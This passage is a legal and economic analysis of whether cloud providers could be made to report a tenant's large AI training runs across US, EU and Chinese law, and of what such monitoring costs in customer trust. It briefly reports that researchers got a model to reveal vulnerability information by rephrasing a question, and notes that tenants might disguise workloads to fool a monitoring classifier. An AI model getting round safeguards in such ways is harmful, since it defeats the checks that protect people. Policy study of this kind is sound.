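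The Act extended the reach of existing orders without creating new grounds for them. Prosecutors usually need a warrant to get content, and T's training is not a crime. An agency with subpoena powers could get T's name, means of payment, and length and type of service. The government would generally have to persuade a court that more detailed records were relevant to a criminal investigation before it could get them. The Act does not require providers to decrypt data, so if T alone holds the keys to its files, the provider can hand over only encrypted copies.

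### Foreign-intelligence directives

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies direct service providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a service provider to include companies with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. The older definition already covered cloud companies, so the change mattered more to businesses such as data-centre landlords. Critics argued that the wider definition could dramatically expand surveillance, CyberScoop reported.

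Congress then let the scheme lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 ended automatically on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force continue until they expire, and a special court can still enforce them. A provider that refuses to comply with one risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). That would come to $22.5 million over T's 90-day reservation.

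Collection under the existing Section 702 orders can run until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 20 November 2026). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and others oppose renewal without major reforms. One bill would extend Section 702 unchanged, and another would narrow the definition of a service provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' information.

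T could be a target under the remaining orders, because the statute counts companies as persons, but officials would need a foreign-intelligence purpose. A directive can require a provider to give continuing help and keep it secret, so T might never learn of it. If Congress does not renew the law, the agencies will generally need an individual order and probable cause to believe that T is a foreign power or its agent, which would be hard to show for an ordinary AI developer. Both powers are for gathering intelligence on particular targets and would be a poor basis for routine reports on training runs.

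### What European and Chinese law forbid

Article 48 of the GDPR covers foreign judgments and administrative decisions that require a company to transfer or disclose personal data. European authorities may recognise or enforce them only if they rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for transfers, so it is not an absolute ban. But the provider would still need a ground for the transfer and a legal basis for using the data, and an American order supplies neither.

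Most of what a US regulator would want to know about T is not personal data. Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has covered any non-personal data that a cloud provider holds in the EU, which appears to include the provider's own meter readings. The provider must take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data if access would conflict with EU or member-state law.

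The provider can withhold T's chip-hours only if it identifies a law that disclosing them would break. The most likely one is Germany's trade-secrets act. Disclosure without T's consent might be unlawful under that act if T had kept the size of its cluster confidential and competitors could profit from knowing it.

If a foreign order conflicts with EU or national law and no international agreement supports it, Article 32 permits disclosure only under three conditions. The foreign legal system must require specific and proportionate reasons for the order, a court there must be able to review the provider's objection, and the court must have the power to consider the interests European law protects. The provider may ask a national authority for its opinion. A provider that is allowed to disclose data must hand over only the minimum and normally tell the customer first.

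Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act do not clearly cover a general reporting statute. Both refer to foreign judgments and decisions, but a statute that made every provider file reports would apply without an individual decision. The provider could therefore argue that Article 48 and the three conditions in Article 32 did not apply. It would still have to follow the GDPR's ordinary transfer rules for any personal data and meet the Data Act's general duty to prevent unlawful government access, which does not depend on an individual order.

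China's Data Security Law is stricter. Under Article 36, organisations and individuals in China need official approval before giving foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies any data stored there, whether or not the data are personal or secret. If a violation has serious consequences, the company faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan and can lose its business licence. If T's cluster were in Shanghai, even reporting its chip-hours to a US export-control investigator would probably require Beijing's approval.

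### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

A French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Microsoft about this conflict on 10 June 2025. The Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists two witnesses, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for schools, town halls and other public bodies.

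Carniaux said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without explicit French authorisation, according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. He added that such a transfer had never happened.

His answer shows that storing data in Europe does not remove an American company's legal obligations. It is not evidence that US authorities have taken the data, and it does not establish what Microsoft could read if a customer held the encryption keys. It also concerned services that Microsoft runs itself, so a French company operating Microsoft's software under licence might be able to answer differently.

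### Three ways to build a sovereign cloud

| | US-owned subsidiary | Locally owned licensee | Disconnected installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Bleu and S3NS in France | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped version |
| Owner of the operator | Amazon, through German companies | Orange and Capgemini own Bleu; Thales controls S3NS, in which Google has a minority stake | The customer or a local contractor |
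| Who employs the operators | Amazon's European companies | The licensee | The customer or its contractor |
| Who can hold the keys | The tenant, or the subsidiary if the tenant uses its key service | The tenant or the licensee | The customer |
| American company's role | Owns the operator and develops the software | Supplies software and updates | Supplies software and updates, which staff load without a live connection |

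Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. The service is separate from Amazon's other regions, has its own billing and metering systems, and, according to Amazon, could keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. This protects customers if a cable fails or if someone at Amazon's Seattle headquarters tries to switch the service off remotely. But Amazon owns the subsidiary that runs the service, so a US judge could order Amazon to obtain a customer's records from it.

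Bleu sells Microsoft's cloud services, and S3NS sells Google's. Their French ownership gives them much better protection against a demand addressed to the American software company, which has no evident right to their customers' records. They still depend on that company for updates, and an update could contain code that reports on customers, so they have to inspect what they install.

A disconnected installation sends nothing to the American supplier in normal operation. Such an installation is practical for a ministry with a few racks of machines, but T would need somebody in Germany to run more than 2,000 servers.

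American suppliers can also receive chip readings without a government order. If Nvidia's fleet-monitoring requirement covered a German licensee, T's readings could reach an American company even though no American owned or operated the cloud.

### The EU's proposed sovereignty levels

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would introduce common definitions of cloud sovereignty. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) attributes the proposal to the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the Act.

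The annexes to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels of assurance for cloud services sold to public bodies:

- Level 1 requires the provider to be established in the EU and to keep customer data there, including telemetry, unless the public body explicitly asks for something else.
- Level 2 lets a foreign company control the provider only if the provider demonstrates that it has measures to prevent foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service.
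- Level 3 excludes providers under foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the foreign country concerned, and requires staff to be EU citizens.
- Level 4 allows no such exception for foreign control. It also requires that no foreign company effectively control how the software develops.

Amazon's subsidiary might reach level 2, but it would have to show that it had prevented the kind of access that Carniaux could not rule out. A licensee without foreign control could qualify for level 3. Both the licensee and a disconnected installation running the same software would probably fail level 4 as long as Microsoft or Google decided how the software changed. The criteria do not cover hardware, so American chips would not disqualify any of the three.

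An American-controlled provider could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognised the United States. Agence Europe reports that, to be recognised, a country must have an EU decision that its data protection is adequate, and its authorities must not be able to use control over a provider to obtain non-personal data unlawfully. Digital Magazin reports that the Commission expects 70 percent of government data to need level 1, 20 percent level 2 and 9 percent level 3.

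T is a private company, so these levels would not apply to it directly. Parliament's draft report would extend them to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* (2026). Training a chatbot would probably not count as a critical activity, but T might share a certified region with a hospital whose work would.

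The proposal's definition of customer data could matter more to T, because it can include telemetry and other data that result from using the service. Under the standard AWS agreement, T's chip-hour figures are not customer content, but a provider that sent them to the US government from a certified region could put its certificate at risk. The proposal also says that a foreign-controlled level 2 provider must not be made to apply foreign embargoes that EU or national law does not recognise. This requirement could conflict with the US remote-access rule of November 2026.

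Opponents say the proposal would cost too much. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that a study funded by an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta estimated the cost at €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion.

### A US reporting duty reaches Tenant T

Suppose Congress requires American cloud companies, and foreign companies they control, to report any customer they know to be training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. T has told its German operator that it plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table covers the case where T has not consented to a report and no treaty covers it.

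| Structure | Who receives the demand | What it can see | Law it may break by reporting | Law it may break by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned subsidiary | The American parent | Through the subsidiary: T's declaration, chips, hours, bills and power draw | GDPR for personal data; Data Act and German trade-secrets law for confidential business data | The US reporting law |
| Locally owned licensee | The American software company | Possibly licence fees based on total use, but not T's records | Perhaps only its contract with the licensee | The US reporting law, if it knows about T |
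| Disconnected installation | The American supplier | Sales records and support requests | Its contract, and German trade-secrets law if those records are confidential | Probably none, because it sold equipment and is not renting out a cloud |

The conflict is sharpest for the subsidiary. Its American parent can be fined in the United States for withholding T's declaration, while a German regulator can act against the subsidiary for sending it. T would also have a claim under its contract. Leaving out names would solve most of the GDPR problem, but not the trade-secrets problem.

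The parent company may already hold some of the information in its home country. T's payments of about $24 million a month could stand out in the group's financial accounts. If those accounts are kept in Seattle, the parent could comply with an order for them without anyone retrieving data from Germany. A provider that promises sovereignty should therefore check what information its finance department receives, as well as where its servers are.

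The US government could try to serve a German licensee directly, but it would need a court with jurisdiction over that company. Having a related company in the United States is generally not enough to establish jurisdiction. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to let Argentinian plaintiffs sue the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina merely because its American subsidiary did business in California. If a court did have jurisdiction, the licensee would face the same conflict as Amazon's subsidiary.

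The US government would still have some influence over the licensee, because it could make T's reporting a condition of an export licence for new chips, or restrict software updates. If the licensee refused, it might be unable to expand or maintain its service.

### Existing records and new monitoring

The CLOUD Act covers data that a provider already has. If Amazon's German subsidiary records T's monthly chip-hours, a valid order can compel the subsidiary to disclose that record. The Act does not require it to install a meter to measure the second-by-second power draw of T's cluster if it has never done so. Prosecutors can make a provider preserve existing records while they seek an order, but they cannot make it start collecting new ones.

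A duty to monitor would need a different statute. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A law that required "cloud providers" to look for large training runs, without mentioning facilities abroad, would therefore probably not cover a German data centre. Congress could expressly include foreign subsidiaries, but those subsidiaries would still need a legal basis under European law to collect any new personal data.

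The distinction is less clear when a government asks providers how they detect something. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American providers to describe the tools they and their foreign resellers used to detect certain large training runs. A provider without such tools could have said so, but it would have had a strong incentive to build some.

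The proposal would also have required a provider to end its relationship with any reseller that did not fix identified problems within 30 days. A licensee like Bleu might have been outside the rule because it runs its own service instead of reselling Microsoft's, but an ordinary German reseller renting T's chips from an American cloud would have been covered. The difference could matter to T even if the licensee and the reseller were both German and advertised themselves as "sovereign".

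Orders for existing records also give providers a reason to delete records sooner. If the German operator kept T's detailed readings for only a week, an order in the second month would produce few of them. The operator could not delete readings after receiving the order, and it would still have to keep the records needed for billing and tax.

### How courts weigh comity

When American and foreign laws conflict, US courts consider *comity*, the respect owed to another country's laws and interests. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special procedure for challenging an order for content, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Germany and the EU appear not to, so T's provider would have to rely on the general rules.

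Those rules come largely from *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), in which people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sought documents from French manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosure did not prevent an American court from ordering it. Judges should consider how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and how the result would affect each country's interests. Many courts also consider the hardship to the company.

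Courts often favour disclosure in national-security cases. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that refused to produce records in an investigation into North Korean sanctions violations. The banks said Chinese law required the US government to request the records through the Chinese government, but the courts doubted that Beijing would help in time.

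T's provider would have a better argument, because US officials could more plausibly get the information from German or EU authorities. The figures came from Germany, and T would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell its model in the EU. The provider would have a weaker case against a narrow request, such as one for T's total chip-hours, than against an order for T's training data.

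A provider that refused an American inspection order for 90 days, at $50,000 a day, would owe $4.5 million, far less than the GDPR's maximum fine of 4 percent of worldwide turnover. But American judges can raise daily fines until a company complies, and a European regulator would rarely impose the maximum for one report. A provider therefore cannot reliably decide which law to obey by comparing the fines.

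European authorities do not apply the same balancing test. The GDPR permits some transfers for important reasons of public interest, but only if EU or member-state law recognises the interest. A regulator could take American pressure into account when setting a fine, although this would not make the transfer lawful.

A general reporting statute would give courts even less opportunity to weigh comity, because the report would be due before any judge had considered the provider's conflicting commitments abroad. The provider might have to refuse or file an incomplete report, then raise the conflict when the government tried to penalise it. Congress could avoid this by letting providers apply to a court before the deadline.

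### Ways to avoid the conflict

The provider could report to the host government instead. Under the US Stored Communications Act, an American provider may voluntarily give T's usage data to the Commission, though European law and T's contract could still prevent it. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The US government would then get the report from the Commission, without making the provider break European law. But the US government would also depend on the Commission to act quickly. T's cluster can reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days, and T may notify the Commission as late as two weeks after that.

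Reporting only the size of clusters would reduce the information that crosses the border. The parent could report that one customer in Germany had reserved 16,384 H100s for 90 days, without naming T or saying what it was training. If T had the only cluster of that size in Germany, competitors might recognise it, so reporting sizes in broad ranges would protect it better. Officials could use these reports to count large clusters, but they would need another procedure to identify the tenant when they had a specific reason to do so.

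A bilateral agreement would give a report the clearest legal basis, because both Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act recognize foreign orders based on international agreements. An ordinary CLOUD Act agreement would not be enough, because those agreements cover orders in investigations of serious crime and T's run is lawful. The United States and the EU would need an agreement on training reports that specified the threshold, the permitted information and the authority that receives it. They began negotiating over criminal evidence in 2019 and do not appear to have finished, so an agreement on training reports could also take years.

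Tenant consent is the quickest solution. T can release the provider from its confidentiality promise and allow it to disclose T's business data, which also removes most of the trade-secrets problem. T cannot consent for its engineers, so the report should contain no login records or names. The consent should name the recipient and the figures, and T should receive a copy before the provider sends anything.

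A customer's consent might not be enough to allow data transfers from a region certified under the EU proposal. At level 2, one rule lets a public customer explicitly require its data to leave the EU, while another forbids "in any case" the transfer of data generated by using the service. Parliament and the Council would have to reconcile these rules before a provider could safely rely on a customer's consent.

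The provider should ask T for consent before handing over the machines. If T refuses, the provider can usually decline the reservation without breaking either country's law. Once the run has started, the provider may have to choose between a US penalty and breaking its promises in Germany.

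## What monitoring costs in customer trust

A provider that asks Tenant T for a declaration before handing over the machines could lose a $71 million order to a competitor that asks nothing. Companies tend to call this a loss of trust, but it includes several different costs:

- Existing tenants leave or let their reservations lapse.
- Other companies never become tenants, and the provider may not find out that they considered it.
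- Tenants stay but want something in return, such as a lower price or an exemption.
- The provider and its tenants spend more on encryption and separate facilities.
- Tenants become less candid. They give vague declarations or disguise their work, which makes the provider's readings less reliable.

A provider's records show how many customers left, but the provider may have to guess why. It has no record of orders it never received, so most estimates of lost business rely on surveys and assumptions.

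### Forecasts and outcomes after 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained foreigners' data from American internet companies. Two months later, in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in sales over three years.

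Castro had little evidence for his estimates. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56 percent said they were less likely to use one. His lower estimate assumed that American companies would lose about 10 percent of the foreign market, and his higher one assumed 20 percent. James Staten, an analyst at the research company Forrester, thought American customers might move abroad too and that other countries' providers would also suffer. He put the possible loss at up to $180 billion by 2016.

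Amazon's cloud revenue nearly quadrupled over those years, from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That growth is hard to reconcile with a mass departure of customers, and it makes Staten's figure look far too high. But Castro had predicted that American companies would get a smaller share of a growing market, not that their sales would shrink. If Amazon's cloud revenue would have reached $13.2 billion in 2016 without the disclosures, they cost it $1 billion in sales that year, and its published accounts would not show the loss. ITIF claimed in 2015 that the total loss would probably far exceed $35 billion, but it did not calculate a new figure.

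A few losses are well documented. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon, citing what the disclosures had revealed about companies' relations with foreign intelligence agencies. Google and Microsoft also spent money encrypting the links between their data centres.

Customers' willingness to pay for protection was less certain. Microsoft opened a German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customer data. It stopped accepting new customers in 2018, saying customers' needs had changed. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lagged behind it in features, so it could have failed even if German customers still worried about American access.

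All of this followed the exposure of secret government surveillance. An open check of T's chip-hours would probably cause less alarm, so the 2013 forecasts are a poor guide to its cost.

### Surveys and moves in 2025 and 2026

In a mid-2025 Gartner survey of 241 technology executives in Western Europe, 61 percent said geopolitics would make their organisations rely more on local or regional cloud providers. But Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that European providers had about 15 percent of their home market, the same as in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70 percent. Cloud contracts can last for years, so decisions made in 2025 might not affect market shares until later.

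Some organisations did move, and others announced plans to. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein said in October 2025 that it had transferred more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to open-source programs. The International Criminal Court confirmed the same month that it would replace Microsoft's office software, after the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor. In January 2026 the French government said its departments would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a French video service by 2027.

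These decisions concerned office software, and the organisations mostly wanted to avoid depending on American companies that could cut them off. French senators had asked Microsoft in 2025 about US authorities obtaining data, which is closer to T's concern. But none of these organisations cited a provider's inspection of rented servers as its reason for leaving.

Airbus's plans are more relevant to infrastructure. The Register reported in December 2025 that the company was preparing a tender, worth more than €50 million, to move important applications to a European-controlled cloud. The executive in charge put the chance of finding a suitable provider at about 80 percent. A customer that fails to find one will stay with its American provider, so its continued payments are weak evidence that it trusts that provider.

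### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

The best recent evidence comes from a dispute over a hosted AI model. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic checked their prompts and then discarded them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the new requirement overrode those agreements, so customers lost a protection they had negotiated. The retained prompts and answers are customer content, although news reports often call them "usage logs".

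Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one kind of misuse that the company wanted to detect, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. By default no employee could read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. The company expected customers to dislike the retention rule. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company acknowledged real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

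According to Reuters, The Verge reported the next day that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the change. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* described a wider reaction. The table draws on both reports, as relayed by Reuters and Tom's Hardware.

| Customer | Reported response | Kind of cost |
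|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Limited employees' use of Fable 5 during a legal review | Less use |
| Nvidia | Used Anthropic's models only for less sensitive work, and its own for the rest | Less use |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor | Barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work | Less use |
| Novo Nordisk, a drug company | Kept using Claude for some tasks, but without proprietary data | Less use |
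| Palantir, a data-analysis company | Demanded an irrevocable zero-retention guarantee before offering the models through its software | A delayed sale and a demand for concessions |
| An unnamed US utility | Cancelled a planned test of Fable | A lost sale |

The Verge relied on unnamed sources, and The Information on people familiar with the matter. Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen did not immediately respond to Reuters. None of the reports gives a sum of money. The utility had wanted to know whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure, so that sale might have been large. It might also have failed for other reasons.

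Anthropic's response is stronger evidence that customers objected, because the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate complaints about its own product. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores monitoring data with customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that an Anthropic executive told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours developing the system with customers. OpenAI had announced its competing system for monitoring without retention in August, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

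An early version became available on 23 November. Metz says the 30-day requirement remains, but customers that store their own records hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the records for signs of sophisticated attacks. Both companies receive an alert if it finds any, but only the customer can see the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that customers must provide staff to handle the alerts, and Anthropic says their cloud provider will bill them for storage.

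Anthropic may change or withdraw the zero retention it offers eligible customers in the meantime. This helps explain why Palantir asked for a guarantee that Anthropic could not revoke.

The effect on sales is unclear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, but considers this slow by Anthropic's standards and mentions the retention rule as one possible reason. Other possible reasons include customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's other models, OpenAI's release of a strong competitor and seasonal demand. As with Amazon after 2013, revenue could grow quickly and still be lower than it would otherwise have been.

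### Why rented servers are different

Anthropic's rule changed the retention period for content that the service already handled. T's provider does not need to read T's training script, so T would have a stronger objection than Fable's customers had if the provider opened it. Checking the chip-hours on T's bill should cause much less resistance.

The number of companies a customer has to trust also differs. Microsoft warns that when a customer uses Fable through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, the model's developer controls the retained data. The customer therefore has to trust that developer as well as Microsoft. T deals with one provider if it rents that provider's own machines.

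A company that dislikes Fable's terms can send its next prompt to another model, but T would have to find another 16,384 connected chips and move its data. T might therefore stay with a provider it no longer trusts, then choose a different one for its next model.

### When the provider also builds models

AI developers have a particular reason to worry about inspection, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to companies whose models compete with their own. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its cloud providers might favour their own products in pricing or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

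Anthropic still rents computing from competitors. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This is weak evidence that Anthropic trusts SpaceXAI, because few companies can supply that much capacity. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts are also non-cancellable, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. A developer with such a contract could not easily leave if its provider started inspecting workloads.

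Amazon has put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so a smaller developer on Amazon's cloud might also fear that Amazon would help Anthropic as well as its own model builders. Owning part of a tenant does not guarantee that a provider will side with it, either. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the findings to the White House. The researchers had tested a released product, so the reports do not suggest that Amazon looked at Anthropic's private workloads.

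There appears to be no public case of a major cloud provider using a tenant's training workload to improve its own models. Amazon's online shop is a worrying comparison. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers to develop competing products, against company policy. In December 2022 the European Commission accepted Amazon's promise that its retail business would not use sellers' non-public data, without finding that Amazon had broken the law. An independent trustee monitors Amazon's compliance.

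A conflict of interest could also affect whom the provider investigates. Semafor raised this problem in 2023, when the White House was considering a rule requiring cloud companies to report large purchases of computing power. Under that rule, Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, would have had to report a start-up to the government if it rented Microsoft's machines to build a competitor to ChatGPT. A fixed size threshold would limit this problem because the provider would have to question T and its own business partners on the same terms.

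### What losing 1 percent would cost

Suppose a provider has yearly revenue of $100 billion and 300 tenants large enough to question. These figures and the assumptions in the table are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and meter checks | 40 hours of staff time per tenant, at $150 an hour | $1.8 million |
| Outside audits | 30 tenants, at $200,000 each | $6 million |
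| Discounts | 2 percent for all 300 tenants, which together spend $30 billion | $600 million |
| Departures | 1 percent of total revenue | $1 billion |

The questions and audits would cost $7.8 million, while losing 1 percent of revenue would cost about 128 times as much. Even if the questions and audits were ten times as expensive, the provider's decision would depend mainly on how tenants reacted. The discounts could cost almost as much as the departures, and a provider that counted only the tenants that left would overlook the discounts.

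At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster like T's brings in about $287 million a year, so three or four departures of that size would make up the whole billion. The provider would find it hard to prove that monitoring had caused them, because if 30 of its 300 large tenants normally leave each year, the number could easily rise or fall by five through chance.

The profit a provider loses when a tenant leaves over monitoring depends on demand for chips. If the tenant's machines stand idle, profit falls by nearly the full amount of the tenant's payments, because the provider has already paid for the hardware. If other customers are waiting for chips, the provider can rent the machines to them and lose very little. Introducing checks is therefore cheaper during a shortage, although tenants that accepted them reluctantly may leave when the shortage ends.

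### Whether any monitoring destroys trust

The Fable dispute suggests that customers will accept some forms of monitoring, although opponents sometimes argue that they will accept none. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to Anthropic's staff doing the review, not to review itself. Many had legal duties that restricted who could see their material, and they already employed people cleared to read it. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, publicly supported a system in which Anthropic's software still looks for misuse. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and a company that rejected all monitoring would probably not have helped to design the system.

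In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security expects the objections to fade, as the early outcry over storing company data in the cloud did. Donald McFarlane of Xcape argues in the same article that a provider should treat data like property left in its care and use it only for the agreed purpose. Neither offers data, and their views are compatible if the provider and the customer agree on the purpose first.

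Monitoring can also make customers less candid without driving them away. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after the 2013 disclosures. Readers could keep using Wikipedia while avoiding articles that might attract attention. Companies may behave differently, but T could likewise remain a customer and give its jobs misleading names, or change its workload to confuse a classifier. Such disguises would make classifiers less accurate and monitoring less useful.

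### Whether a rule for every provider removes the cost

If the law made every provider ask the same questions, T could not avoid them by moving from Amazon to Google. Anthropic's concern that competitors might not follow its retention rule supports this argument, as does OpenAI's decision to advertise an alternative. Microsoft and OpenAI backed customer checks in 2023, according to Semafor. An established provider may prefer a common rule to acting alone, particularly if smaller competitors would find it harder to comply.

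But T could still avoid a US rule by buying its own chips or renting from a foreign company the rule doesn't cover. Tom's Hardware reports that Northrop Grumman, an American aerospace company, runs open-source models on servers disconnected from outside networks. Fable's customers could not avoid the retention rule by changing cloud provider, yet several reportedly restricted their use of the model.

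In the calculation above, suppose that $700 million of the lost revenue would go to other American providers and $300 million to foreign providers or customers' own data centres. A monitoring rule for all American providers might prevent the $700 million loss but not the $300 million one. It also would not reassure a tenant that fears its provider will use the readings to compete with it, since every American provider would have to collect them.

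### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Notice helps customers decide what to put on a service, but the evidence that it earns their trust is weak. Microsoft's terms allowed it to search the French blogger's Hotmail account, but it still abandoned such searches after public criticism. Anthropic announced its retention rule, and customers still objected. Vague notice seems to hurt trust more, as C Spire's complaint about "technical usage data" suggests. Before it signs, T should see the list of readings and know who may receive them.

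Limiting how the data could be used did not satisfy Fable's customers either. Anthropic had promised not to train models on the retained data, but Palantir and the utility reportedly wanted a guarantee that it would not keep the data at all. Customers responded better once they could hold the records and keys themselves. T's provider cannot give up its electricity meters, but it could delete the detailed readings before anyone else in the company finds a use for them.

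Separating the compliance team from the provider's model developers is a sensible precaution, but banks' experience shows that information can still pass between separated teams. *Information Flows Within Financial Conglomerates* (Massa and Rehman, 2008) studied mutual funds that belonged to the same groups as banks. After a bank lent to a company, the group's funds bought more of that company's shares than other funds did, and profited from them. The Amazon seller case raises the same doubt about internal policies. The provider should therefore use technical controls to block developers' access to T's readings, and record every attempt to open them.

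Outside audits vary in quality. Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* that websites with one well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The certifier had lax standards, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. An auditor would protect T better if it did not depend on the provider for work and could test the provider's access records. The auditor could ask a model developer to try to open T's power readings, then check that the system blocked and logged the attempt.
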